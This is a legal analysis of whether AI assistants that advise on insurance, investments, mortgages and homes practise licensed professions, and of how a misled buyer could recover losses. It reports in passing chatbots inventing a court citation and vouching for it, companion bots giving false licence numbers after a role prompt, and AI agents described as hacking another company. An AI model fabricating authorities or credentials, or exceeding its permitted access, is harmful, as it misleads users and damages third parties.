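ChatGPT looks more like Tokyo Joe's email service than Lowe's newsletter. Suppose the man with the $100,000 house deposit had subscribed to ChatGPT instead of using a robo-adviser. He links his accounts, says he is young and comfortable with risk, and asks how to invest the money. ChatGPT gives him a personal recommendation that nobody else will receive, which is to put 80% in a named stock fund.

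The SEC treats robo-advisers as advisers even though they run the same software for every client. This weakens an argument OpenAI could make, that it publishes one general tool for everyone and the user produces the answer by typing a question, much as he might with a spreadsheet. Unlike a general assistant, a robo-adviser advertises itself as an adviser, but the Act's definition concerns what a business does, and advertising is only one sign of that.

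Unlicensed assistants therefore seem most exposed when they deal with investments. The SEC has brought no case on the question, and Daly's remarks in February 2026 suggest that its staff have not decided it. To be safe, a provider could try to register under the exemption for internet advisers, and would then owe its users a fiduciary duty.

### Homes and mortgages

California defines a real estate broker as someone who, for compensation and on another person's behalf, does things such as buying or selling property, negotiating a purchase, seeking out buyers or sellers, or obtaining listings. Telling a buyer what a house is worth is not on that list, so the parties who consulted ChatGPT about the $50 million home were probably not using an unlicensed broker. An AI agent that bargained with the seller would come much closer to doing a broker's work.

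The SAFE Act, the federal law on licensing mortgage originators, applies to an individual who takes a mortgage application and offers or negotiates the terms for gain. The regulations define an individual as a natural person, which excludes software, though states also license mortgage companies. The Truth in Lending Act is much wider, covering any person who helps a consumer get a mortgage for compensation or gain. It counts advice on rates, fees and other terms as help, so a chatbot that compares two lenders' offers for a paying subscriber is helping in this sense. Whether the subscription counts as compensation for that help is untested.

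| Purchase | Answer that probably needs no licence | Answer that might need one |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Standard homeowner's policies exclude floods | Apply for this insurer's flood policy, which suits your house |
| Investments | An index fund holds the shares in an index | With your savings and age, put 80% in this fund |
| Home | Similar houses nearby sold for about $400,000 | I have offered the seller $390,000 for you |
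| Mortgage | A fixed rate stays the same for the whole term | Take this lender's loan, and here is your completed application |

### When courts treated software as a practitioner

The best-known ruling against a software provider is *In re Reynoso* (2007), from the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. He entered his debts, income and property, and the software determined which form each item belonged on, selected the legal exemptions that would let him keep property and supplied the citations. The site described its software as an expert system that knew the law. The trustee handling his bankruptcy found errors in the papers and took the website's operator to court.

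The operator argued that it only sold software, which the customer used himself. The judges found that the operator had practised law without a licence by offering "personalized—albeit automated—counsel". They relied both on what the software did and on what the site claimed about it. They limited the ruling to those facts, leaving open whether the software alone, without those claims, would have counted as unlicensed practice.

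A provider that says its assistant is no substitute for a professional therefore removes one of the two grounds in *Reynoso*. The other ground remains, because a modern assistant tailors its answers far more than the bankruptcy form-filling software did.

Texas settled a similar dispute by changing its law. In 1999 a federal judge banned sales in the state of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. Within months the legislature exempted software and websites from the ban on unlicensed legal practice if they carry a clear notice that they do not replace a lawyer's advice. The appeals court then threw out the ruling. The disclaimer worked because a statute gave it effect, so a disclaimer would not necessarily protect an assistant that recommends insurance.

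In *ForSaleByOwner.com v. Zinnemann* (2004), a federal judge held that California had violated the First Amendment by requiring a property website to have a broker's licence. ForSaleByOwner.com charged owners a flat fee to advertise their homes and gave them information about selling without a broker. Newspapers could run the same kind of advertisements, in print and online, without a licence, and the state could not justify treating the website differently. The company published information and did not negotiate for anyone, so the ruling gives more protection to an assistant that lists homes than to one that recommends which to buy.

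### The free-speech defence

A provider facing a licensing case would almost certainly argue that the assistant's advice is speech, and that a state cannot require a licence to speak. This argument has grown stronger since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. States can still regulate professional conduct if doing so affects speech only incidentally.

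Vizaline, a Mississippi company, used software to turn written descriptions of property boundaries into maps, which it sold to banks. The state's board of surveyors sued it for surveying without a licence. A trial judge dismissed Vizaline's free-speech claim, reasoning that licensing rules do not raise free-speech questions, but the federal appeals court in New Orleans revived the claim in 2020.

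*Upsolve v. James* (2025) is less helpful to providers. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts, mainly on how to fill in the state's form for answering the lawsuit. A trial judge blocked New York from enforcing its licensing law against the volunteers. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed that the law restricted their speech but held that it did so without regard to content. New York therefore had to meet only an intermediate standard, under which the law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to apply that standard.

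Under the intermediate standard, states have a decent chance of defending licences for insurance and investment advice. They can point to buyers ruined by bad advice, and licensing is an old and common way to protect buyers. Upsolve's volunteers were also more sympathetic than a large company would be, because they charged nothing and planned to give narrow advice from a training guide.

It is also uncertain whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

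### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A pending lawsuit by the US arm of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life directly raises the question of whether a provider practises law, a licensed profession, through its chatbot.

Nippon Life (2026) alleges in a complaint filed in Chicago's federal court on 4 March that it began paying Graciela Dela Torre long-term disability benefits in 2019 under a policy she had through her employer. It says it stopped in November 2021 after deciding that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. According to the complaint, she sued and then settled in January 2024, giving up all claims over the policy in exchange for a payment, and the court closed the case for good.

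A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement, and he replied that she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason.

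According to Nippon, she went on to file 21 more motions in the old case and 44 motions and other requests in a new one, all written with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited a court decision that did not exist under the citation given. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the decision, it described the case as if it were real.

Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement.
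- It aided her abuse of the court process.
- It practised law in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It stresses that OpenAI's usage policies did not forbid people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May, arguing that Nippon's complaint should be with the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have" the knowledge and intent that these claims require, because it generates text by predicting likely words. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, finds this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's praise in the same filing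 for ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice.

Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company answers for its product. It said OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring systems. Nippon also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which a group of its AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as knowing certain facts. OpenAI answers such arguments by saying that persistence is not enough and that the legal test is whether the AI desired the result.

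The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish published his analysis.

OpenAI's argument about knowledge and intent is strongest against the first two claims. To interfere with a contract, a defendant must know about the contract and mean to cause the breach, and Nippon cannot prove either just by showing that Dela Torre typed the facts into a chat. According to the complaint, she wanted to reopen the settlement before she asked ChatGPT about it, which makes it harder to say that ChatGPT induced her. But a person who gives legal advice without a licence breaks the law even if they mean no harm, so OpenAI's intentions matter less to the third claim.

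Nippon may have made that claim harder to win by its choice of statute. Illinois has an old law against unlicensed individuals practising law and a 1917 law against corporations doing so. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit, but Nippon sued only under the law on individuals. Insurance law would not raise this problem, because state licensing rules cover both companies and individuals.

Even a clear win for Nippon would leave the law unclear for buyers, because Nippon is a third party that had to respond to the advice. Dela Torre, who followed the advice, is in the buyer's position, but she is not a party to Nippon's suit. She may have lost the most, since she gave up her lawyers and spent a year on a case that her own lawyer had told her was closed.

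### Chatbots that claim a licence

Pennsylvania has chosen an easier target, chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. A state task force began looking for them in February 2026, and in May the state sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. A key part of the state's case is that a chatbot gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number.

White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*, repeated the state's test on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots for the news site Spotlight PA, giving them invented symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave false licence numbers. Replika first said it could not give advice, and gave a number only after he told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

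These medical and legal cases matter to people buying a house or an insurance policy because the licensing laws for those purchases, like the ones for medicine and law, reserve certain work, and usually the title too, for people who have qualified. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) lists financial planning with medicine and law among the fields where people now ask chatbots questions that licensed professionals would normally handle.

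A false licence number is also simple to prove. The chatbot in the Husch Blackwell experiment made a lesser claim when it identified itself as an insurance agent. The large providers can probably train their assistants not to make such claims. That would remove the easy cases, but the assistants could still give the same advice.

### The British perimeter

In the UK, nobody may carry on a regulated financial activity by way of business without authorisation. Regulated activities include advising on the merits of buying a particular investment, insurance policy or mortgage. Giving general information, such as explaining what flood insurance covers, is not a regulated activity. Newspapers and news services are also excluded if their main purpose is not to give such advice.

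In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a solicitor writing for financial advisers, thinks the FCA's treatment of general-purpose chatbots as unregulated deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are legal complications.

Judging a newspaper by its main purpose is sensible because every reader gets the same paper. The test suits a general assistant less well, because people may use it mostly for homework and emails while one user's whole conversation is about which fund to buy. The legal definition of investment advice is also wider for unauthorised firms than for authorised ones. Since 2018 an authorised firm has generally given regulated investment advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, but an unauthorised firm can break the rules by advising on a particular investment without making one.

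The FCA's own review raised more concerns than the regulator's official position suggests. Mills found in July 2026 that the perimeter's foundation, which regulates activities whatever technology a firm uses, was "broadly sound", but he saw strain in three places. General-purpose AI shapes people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, so buyers may lack protection when something goes wrong. Regulated firms say they cannot offer the personal suggestions that chatbots give freely. And as providers begin to earn money from referrals or paid placement, they could build something very like a regulated business before the rules catch up.

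The argument for not requiring AI assistants to be authorised is that most people don't use an adviser anyway. Only about 9% of British consumers take traditional regulated advice, and Mills thinks AI could reach many of the rest. If every assistant needed authorisation, providers might block financial questions. A wrong answer about flood cover is bad, but many buyers would otherwise have asked nobody.

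Mills recommended that the FCA review how people use general-purpose AI for their finances and whether the legal tests still work for conversations with AI. The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. His report is inconsistent about whether the FCA should conduct the review or finish it within three to six months. The six-month period ends in early January 2027.

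It is unclear whether the perimeter review has begun, though the FCA does not seem to have launched it by early December. On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven Mills recommendations into its current work (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). Which one it left out was not reported. Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026).

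The FCA has asked for disclaimers instead. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Rusu acknowledged AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" and called on providers to explain the limits of what their models say about money. Clear disclaimers would help the many users who wrongly think they have a route to redress, but would not give them one.

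On 24 November the FCA went a little further with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that firms' obligations still rest with the business and its senior managers.

### What a finding would give the buyer

If a US court or regulator found that an assistant had done licensed work without a licence, the usual result would be an order to stop and a fine, and sometimes a criminal charge. The fine might make providers more careful, but it normally goes to the state, not to the person who followed the advice.

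Some laws also let the client out of the contract. The man who took his portfolio from ChatGPT could argue that his subscription was a contract with an unregistered adviser and therefore void under the Advisers Act. Under *Transamerica* he would get back his fees but not his losses. On the $20-a-month plan, 18 months of fees come to $360, against a loss of $18,000. A user on the free plan would get nothing. Under the Uniform Securities Act, which many states have adopted in some form, a client of an unregistered adviser can recover fees, interest and legal costs, but needs to show fraud to claim other losses.

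Cancellation helps someone who bought insurance even less. A missing licence does not usually invalidate the policy, and the woman by the river would not want it to, because a refund would not give her the flood cover her policy lacks.

Mortgages are the exception because the Truth in Lending Act requires mortgage originators to hold any licence that federal or state law demands, and lets borrowers sue those who break the rule. Borrowers can claim actual damages, capped at the greater of those damages and three times what the originator earned on the loan, plus legal costs. A borrower whom a chatbot had steered into an expensive loan could recover a substantial sum if a court accepted that the chatbot's provider was an originator, but proving that would be the hardest part of the case.

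Under British law, if an unauthorised business's regulated activity leads someone to make an agreement with an authorised firm, the customer can generally cancel the agreement, recover the money from that firm and claim compensation for having parted with it. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), Russell Adams had moved his pension, worth about £50,000, on the advice of an unauthorised Spanish firm, and then invested in storage units that did badly. The Court of Appeal held that he could recover from the authorised pension company, although its contract with him said that it gave no advice.

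The same rule could in principle help a British investor who bought a fund on a chatbot's recommendation, but only if the chatbot's provider had broken the law, which the FCA does not currently accept. Even then, a court can uphold the agreement if that is fair, and it considers, among other things, whether the seller knew about the unauthorised business. A fund company that did not know its customer had consulted ChatGPT would have a good defence, but one that sold through an app inside ChatGPT might find it harder to claim it did not know.

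Elsewhere, the buyer has to rely on a negligence claim. Breaking a safety law sometimes counts as carelessness in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. A buyer could argue that giving advice without a licence breaks a law meant to protect buyers, so the provider was automatically careless.

Courts have often rejected this reasoning. The classic example is *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a woman sued a chiropractor who had treated her without a medical licence and, she said, left her paralysed. New York's Court of Appeals overturned her $10,000 verdict because the trial judge had let the jury treat the missing licence as evidence of carelessness. The judges reasoned that only bad treatment could have injured her, not the lack of a licence. New York later changed the rule by statute for unlicensed medical practice, but only for claims over injury or death, so the change would not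 help someone who lost money.

In the same judgment, the judges said that a person who offers a doctor's services must meet a doctor's standard of care, with or without a licence. By that reasoning, if a chatbot agreed to act as someone's insurance agent, a court could judge its recommendation against what a competent insurance agent would have recommended. The buyer would still need to prove that the provider owed them a duty and that the recommendation fell short of that standard.

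## Suing the company behind an unlicensed AI assistant

Suppose the owner of the burnt house in New York had used a general AI assistant, at $20 a month, instead of a licensed agent. He described the house and asked how much insurance he needed. The assistant told him $300,000 would be enough to rebuild, so he bought that much coverage from an insurer's website. After the fire, he was $198,200 worse off than he would have been with the $500,000 of coverage he needed. A licensed agent who gave him the same assurance might well have had to pay. To recover the money from the assistant's provider, the owner must first deal with the contract he accepted when he signed up.

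### The terms of use

American courts generally enforce a website's terms, even if the user never read them, as long as the site displayed them clearly and the user did something to accept them, such as clicking a sign-up button next to a notice.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice". Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) include the instruction "don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit users from relying on its assistant, Claude, for advice about securities "or other financial products or services". If home insurance is a financial product, a user who relies on Claude's advice about home cover breaches the contract.

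All three companies also cap what they will pay at a fixed sum or the user's recent fees, whichever is larger.

| Provider | Cap | Most a free user could recover | Most he could recover at $20 a month | Loss left over at $20 a month | Where he must bring the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees | $100 | $240 | $197,960 | Arbitration, unless he opted out in time |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees | $100 | $120 | $198,080 | Courts in San Francisco |
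| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees | $200 | $240 | $197,960 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |

He would recover about 0.1% of his loss. On a $100-a-month plan, OpenAI's cap would rise to $1,200, still less than 1% of it. He might not get even that, because OpenAI also excludes "consequential" losses and would argue that the missing insurance money is a consequential loss.

The caps apply only as far as the law allows, and all three companies chose California law. In California, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for fraud or deliberate harm. Courts there also generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, and Google states that its cap does not cover gross negligence. One bad estimate from a system the provider had tested would almost certainly not qualify.

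A better argument comes from *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). The California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign, because some services matter too much to the public for the supplier to demand such a release. The court considered, among other things, whether the state normally regulates the service and whether customers could pay more to keep their right to sue. Insurance advice is regulated, and none of the three companies' consumer terms lets a user pay more to keep the full right to sue over carelessness. However, a hospital patient has little choice, while the homeowner could have called a licensed agent. Under settled law, a company can usually cap its liability for ordinary carelessness, but whether *Tunkl* protects someone who took insurance advice from an AI assistant is untested.

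OpenAI's arbitration clause would probably keep its users out of most courts. Federal law requires judges to enforce such clauses, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court upheld them even where they ban class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few people think about suing at that point. Those who don't opt out can still sue in small claims court, though California's hears individuals' claims only up to $12,500.

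The arbitration clause does not itself defeat the claim, because an arbitrator can award the full loss if the liability cap turns out to be unenforceable. But arbitrators' decisions don't bind courts and are rarely public. If most ChatGPT users have to arbitrate, courts will take longer to decide what OpenAI owes people who follow its assistant's advice. Early rulings are more likely to come from lawsuits by users of Claude or Gemini, or by outsiders such as Nippon Life that never accepted OpenAI's terms.

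### Does the provider owe him a duty of care?

If the cap fails, he has to show that the provider owed him a duty. For physical injuries, courts usually find one if the danger was foreseeable. They are much more cautious about pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property, because one careless statement can cost thousands of people money.

The claim that best fits a case against the company is negligent misrepresentation, which Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada over its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. Under the usual American version, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions is liable for their financial losses if they were justified in relying on it. New York also requires a special relationship. Its courts ask whether the speaker had or claimed special expertise, whether the listener had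 reason to trust the speaker in particular, and whether the speaker knew what the information was for.

Two older cases support opposite conclusions about the company's liability. In *Free v. Republic Insurance* (1992), a California homeowner repeatedly asked his insurance agents whether his cover was enough to rebuild his house, and they assured him that it was. When the house burned down, the cover fell short. The appeal court held that the agents had no duty to volunteer advice, but had to take reasonable care once they chose to answer him. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an electronic news service lost money after relying on a report that failed to say its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York City judge dismissed the claim, comparing the service to a newspaper and finding no special relationship with one of its many subscribers.

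The homeowner's conversation looks much more like the one in *Free*. He described a particular house, said what the figure was for and got an answer that nobody else received. He also paid the provider directly, whereas most people pay a licensed agent only through the insurer's commission.

The provider would reply that it runs a general service, like Dow Jones, and never claimed to know about insurance. No employee knew he had asked the question, and the provider's terms told him not to rely on the answer. Someone who gives that warning has usually not accepted responsibility for the advice. The provider's best argument may be scale, since an agent who misjudges building costs misleads a few dozen clients, while the same mistake in a popular assistant could mislead a hundred thousand. That could be a reason to protect the provider from ruin or to make it take more care.

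A provider can weaken its legal position by making its product act more like an adviser. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) describe its financial plugins as "for informational purposes only" and state that OpenAI gives no financial or investment advice through them. Yet ChatGPT can use data from a subscriber's linked bank accounts in its answers. The judges in the *Reynoso* bankruptcy case considered both what the software did for its customer and how the company described it, and a court could do the same here.

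If a court did find a duty, it would have to choose, as with a registered adviser's chatbot, whether to judge the company's testing or the answer itself. The homeowner would find it easier to prove that a competent insurance agent would not have given that answer than to prove that the testing was inadequate. No court appears to have made that choice for an unlicensed assistant that advised on a purchase.

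Judging the assistant's answer would help with only some errors, though. A misrepresentation claim needs a false statement, so it covers "$300,000 is enough" but not a failure to ask where the house is or whether the river floods. An assistant that says less therefore reduces its provider's legal risk, but doesn't necessarily make the buyer safer.

The contract can also block a negligence claim. Under the economic loss rule, courts often refuse to let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for purely financial losses, because the contract already divides those risks between them. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule against a homeowner who said his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change his loan. Claims against professionals such as lawyers are an exception, and courts often treat misrepresentation as another. Courts have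 not yet decided whether an AI adviser falls within an exception.

### Why product liability does not reach the loss

A strict product liability claim would let him avoid most of these arguments. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful, and a clause in a consumer contract usually cannot remove that liability.

However, strict liability generally covers only injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself. If a faulty heater had started the fire, its maker would owe him for the house. The AI assistant only left him with a smaller insurance payment, which is pure economic loss. The rule excluding such losses is settled in nearly every state, and it defeats his claim whether or not the assistant is a product.

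Lawyers have given that second question far more attention because of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company that runs the site, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that Character.AI was a service.

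At that stage a judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true. On that basis, the Florida district court held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, and chatbots designed to imitate human mannerisms. The judge relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea in it.

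The ruling departed from the theory that software is not a product, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing from the defence side, call the prevailing one. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the ruling as part of a wider move towards judging digital systems by their design. But it was one trial judge's preliminary decision, and the parties settled in January 2026, before any jury decided whether the app was defective or any appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

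Law professor Eric Goldman thinks the reasoning was wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it communicates, so there is no real line between design and content. He would limit product liability to physical goods.

The line would be hard to draw in the homeowner's case. A wrong rebuilding cost is content, and courts have long refused to treat the information in books as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms lost their case against its publisher. The homeowner could instead complain about the design, such as the assistant giving a rebuilding cost without asking for the floor area or checking current prices. The court in *Winter* left some room for that argument by suggesting that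 software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

*Garcia* may matter more for which companies it allowed plaintiffs to sue than for how it defined a product. The judge let the claims against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that the chatbot's underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had supplied computing services tailored to the chatbot company's needs. Goldman worries that this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what others build with it. A buyer who got bad advice from a small start-up's insurance assistant would want to make the same argument against the large company whose model the start-up used. But he would face the same rule about economic loss, and simply selling access to a model is a weaker connection than the one Garcia alleged.

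A claim over physical harm could at least settle whether a provider owes a duty to people who follow its assistant's advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a man is suing in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If the man wins, the homeowner could cite the ruling on duty but would still have to explain why it should extend to financial losses.

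### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally cannot sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not cover information that a company itself helped to create or develop.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* points out that no one fits neatly as the creator of the sentence "$300,000 will be enough", because the user did not write it, the developer did not choose the words and the model is not a legal person. The Daily Journal article *Defamation by chatbot* considers the argument that a model only rearranges other people's words. Citing the law professor Eugene Volokh, it answers that people also speak by rearranging words they have heard, and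 nobody thinks that excuses them.

The second view seems more likely to win when an assistant works out a figure for a particular house. A provider would have a better defence if its assistant had accurately quoted a contractor's website that was wrong. Many answers mix quoted and generated content, because assistants search the web and then calculate or summarise.

According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts seem more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks for an early dismissal. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, describe one such case, *Bouck*, in which a judge accepted that a platform's AI advertising tools could make it a creator of unlawful advertisements. That decision is preliminary and binds no other court. Section 230 is therefore untested as a defence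 in cases about purchases made with AI assistants, and it is probably a weak one.

The free-speech defence does not look much stronger in a negligence case. The Florida district court declined to treat the chatbots' output as speech partly because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a model should count. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because stringing words together is what speech is. He may well be right, but treating the output as speech would not end the homeowner's case. Clients can sue lawyers and insurance agents for bad advice, even though that advice also consists of words. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court described malpractice claims as a traditional form of regulation that affects speech only incidentally. The provider would answer that it is more like the publisher in *Winter* than a lawyer, so the parties would again be arguing over whether it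 was acting as the homeowner's adviser.

### Proving that the answer caused the loss

The homeowner would find it no harder than he would against a licensed agent to show that he would have bought more cover if given the right figure. Showing that he was justified in trusting the answer is harder, because the provider told him not to rely on it and he could have called an insurer. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a defamation case that OpenAI won partly because its disclaimers meant that no reasonable person could have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. The facts were unusually good for OpenAI, because the journalist who received the false statement doubted it, checked it and never published it. A homeowner who believed the answer and acted on it is in a better position. His claim also depends on whether he was entitled to use the answer, rather than on what it meant to him as a reader,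 which is the concern in defamation.

Disclaimers become less convincing as providers advertise their assistants for financial questions and hundreds of millions of people use them that way. In a negligence claim, a jury could also find both sides at fault. If it assigned the plaintiff half the blame for not checking, he would receive $99,100.

A user who never read an AI assistant's terms of use is still bound by them, and would struggle to argue that the provider should have worded its disclaimers more strongly. In *Garcia*, the Florida district court noted that failing to read a product's warning defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate, because a better one would have gone unread too.

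The buyer's chat history should prove what the assistant told him, if he kept it for three years. Someone who deleted the conversation or used a temporary chat may have only their memory of the advice. A licensed agent's firm often keeps a record of its advice, and regulators require some advisers to keep one, but no licensing rule requires the provider of a general assistant to do so.

To prove carelessness, he would also want to know how often the assistant gets such questions wrong. If his lawyers could ask the same model the same question 200 times and it gave a figure under $400,000 in 30 of them, they could argue that ordinary testing would have found the problem. But the provider may have retired that model by the time of the fire. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, so the provider could blame the way he described the house. The provider's internal test results would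 resolve many of these questions, but he would usually have less power to demand them in arbitration than in court. Together, these difficulties could make the claim cost more than it is worth, even though none of them legally bars it.

### Consumer protection law

Under consumer protection law, a buyer does not have to show that the company owed him a duty. A company that misleads consumers about its service breaks the law whether or not it was their adviser.

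DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In an order that became final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

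The same reasoning would apply to a company that sold a "robot insurance agent" without testing it. It is less useful against the large providers, which are careful to say that their assistants are not insurance agents. An FTC order also doesn't compensate people for bad advice they followed, and the $193,000 is less than this one homeowner lost.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but most states have similar laws that let them. New York's lets consumers recover actual losses caused by a misleading business practice, without proving that the business meant to mislead. California's Consumer Legal Remedies Act also allows damages, and consumers cannot waive their rights under it, which would help them challenge the cap. The act protects only people who bought or leased something, so users of a free plan would have trouble relying on it.

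He would still need to identify something misleading. A wrong estimate in a private chat is probably not a misleading business practice by itself. An assistant's false claim to be a licensed insurance agent is a much stronger basis for a lawsuit. In *Garcia*, the Florida district court let a consumer protection claim proceed over chatbots that insisted they were real people and some that posed as licensed therapists, but noted that the complaint never specifically alleged that the boy believed the therapists were licensed. A buyer should therefore be ready to show that he believed the false claim and acted on it.

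The measure of loss also varies. Under Florida's statute, for instance, courts usually award the difference between the value of the service promised and the service delivered, which is almost nothing for a $20 subscription. It is settled that these laws apply to AI companies, but not whether they can make a provider pay for a bad purchase.

### When the vendor acts for a licensed business

Under another theory, a software vendor is liable as the legal agent of its business customer, meaning that it acts on the customer's behalf. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley alleged that the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday replied that it was neither his employer nor an employment agency.

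In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency but let the case continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had given it a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not be an agent, because it takes no part in the decision. In 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40.

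This would not help a homeowner who used a general assistant on his own, because no business had delegated anything to the assistant's provider. It could help if he had used an insurance agency's chatbot and the agency had gone bankrupt. He could argue that the agency had delegated its advice to the chatbot's vendor, so the vendor should be directly liable for it. A buyer misled inside an insurer's app in ChatGPT might make a similar argument against OpenAI, if the insurer relied on ChatGPT to explain its policies.

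The theory is much weaker outside employment because the discrimination laws that Mobley relied on expressly cover an employer's agents, and negligence law has no equivalent. The homeowner would still have to show that the vendor owed him a duty of care that covered financial loss. The theory also goes against a trend that Ritchey and colleagues see in real estate, where states are moving liability from AI developers to the professionals who use their tools. The theory is untested for insurance, investments and home purchases.

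### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and AB 316 would bar that argument in California.

AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. A provider can still argue that it owed no duty, that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that the user was partly to blame. It can also argue, as OpenAI does in the Nippon Life case, that a claim requires knowledge or intent and that software has neither. The homeowner does not need to prove intent for negligence, so AB 316 helps him a little, mainly by stopping the provider from arguing that the AI acted on its own when it gave a surprising answer.

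### Europe

The EU has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software and AI systems, even when customers use them online. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. A company cannot limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect.

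The directive would still not help a homeowner in Paris with the same loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data, and its preamble states that pure economic loss does not trigger liability. The preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), under the older directive, the EU's highest court ruled that bad advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A reader had injured herself by leaving grated horseradish on her skin for hours after a column misstated how long to keep it on.

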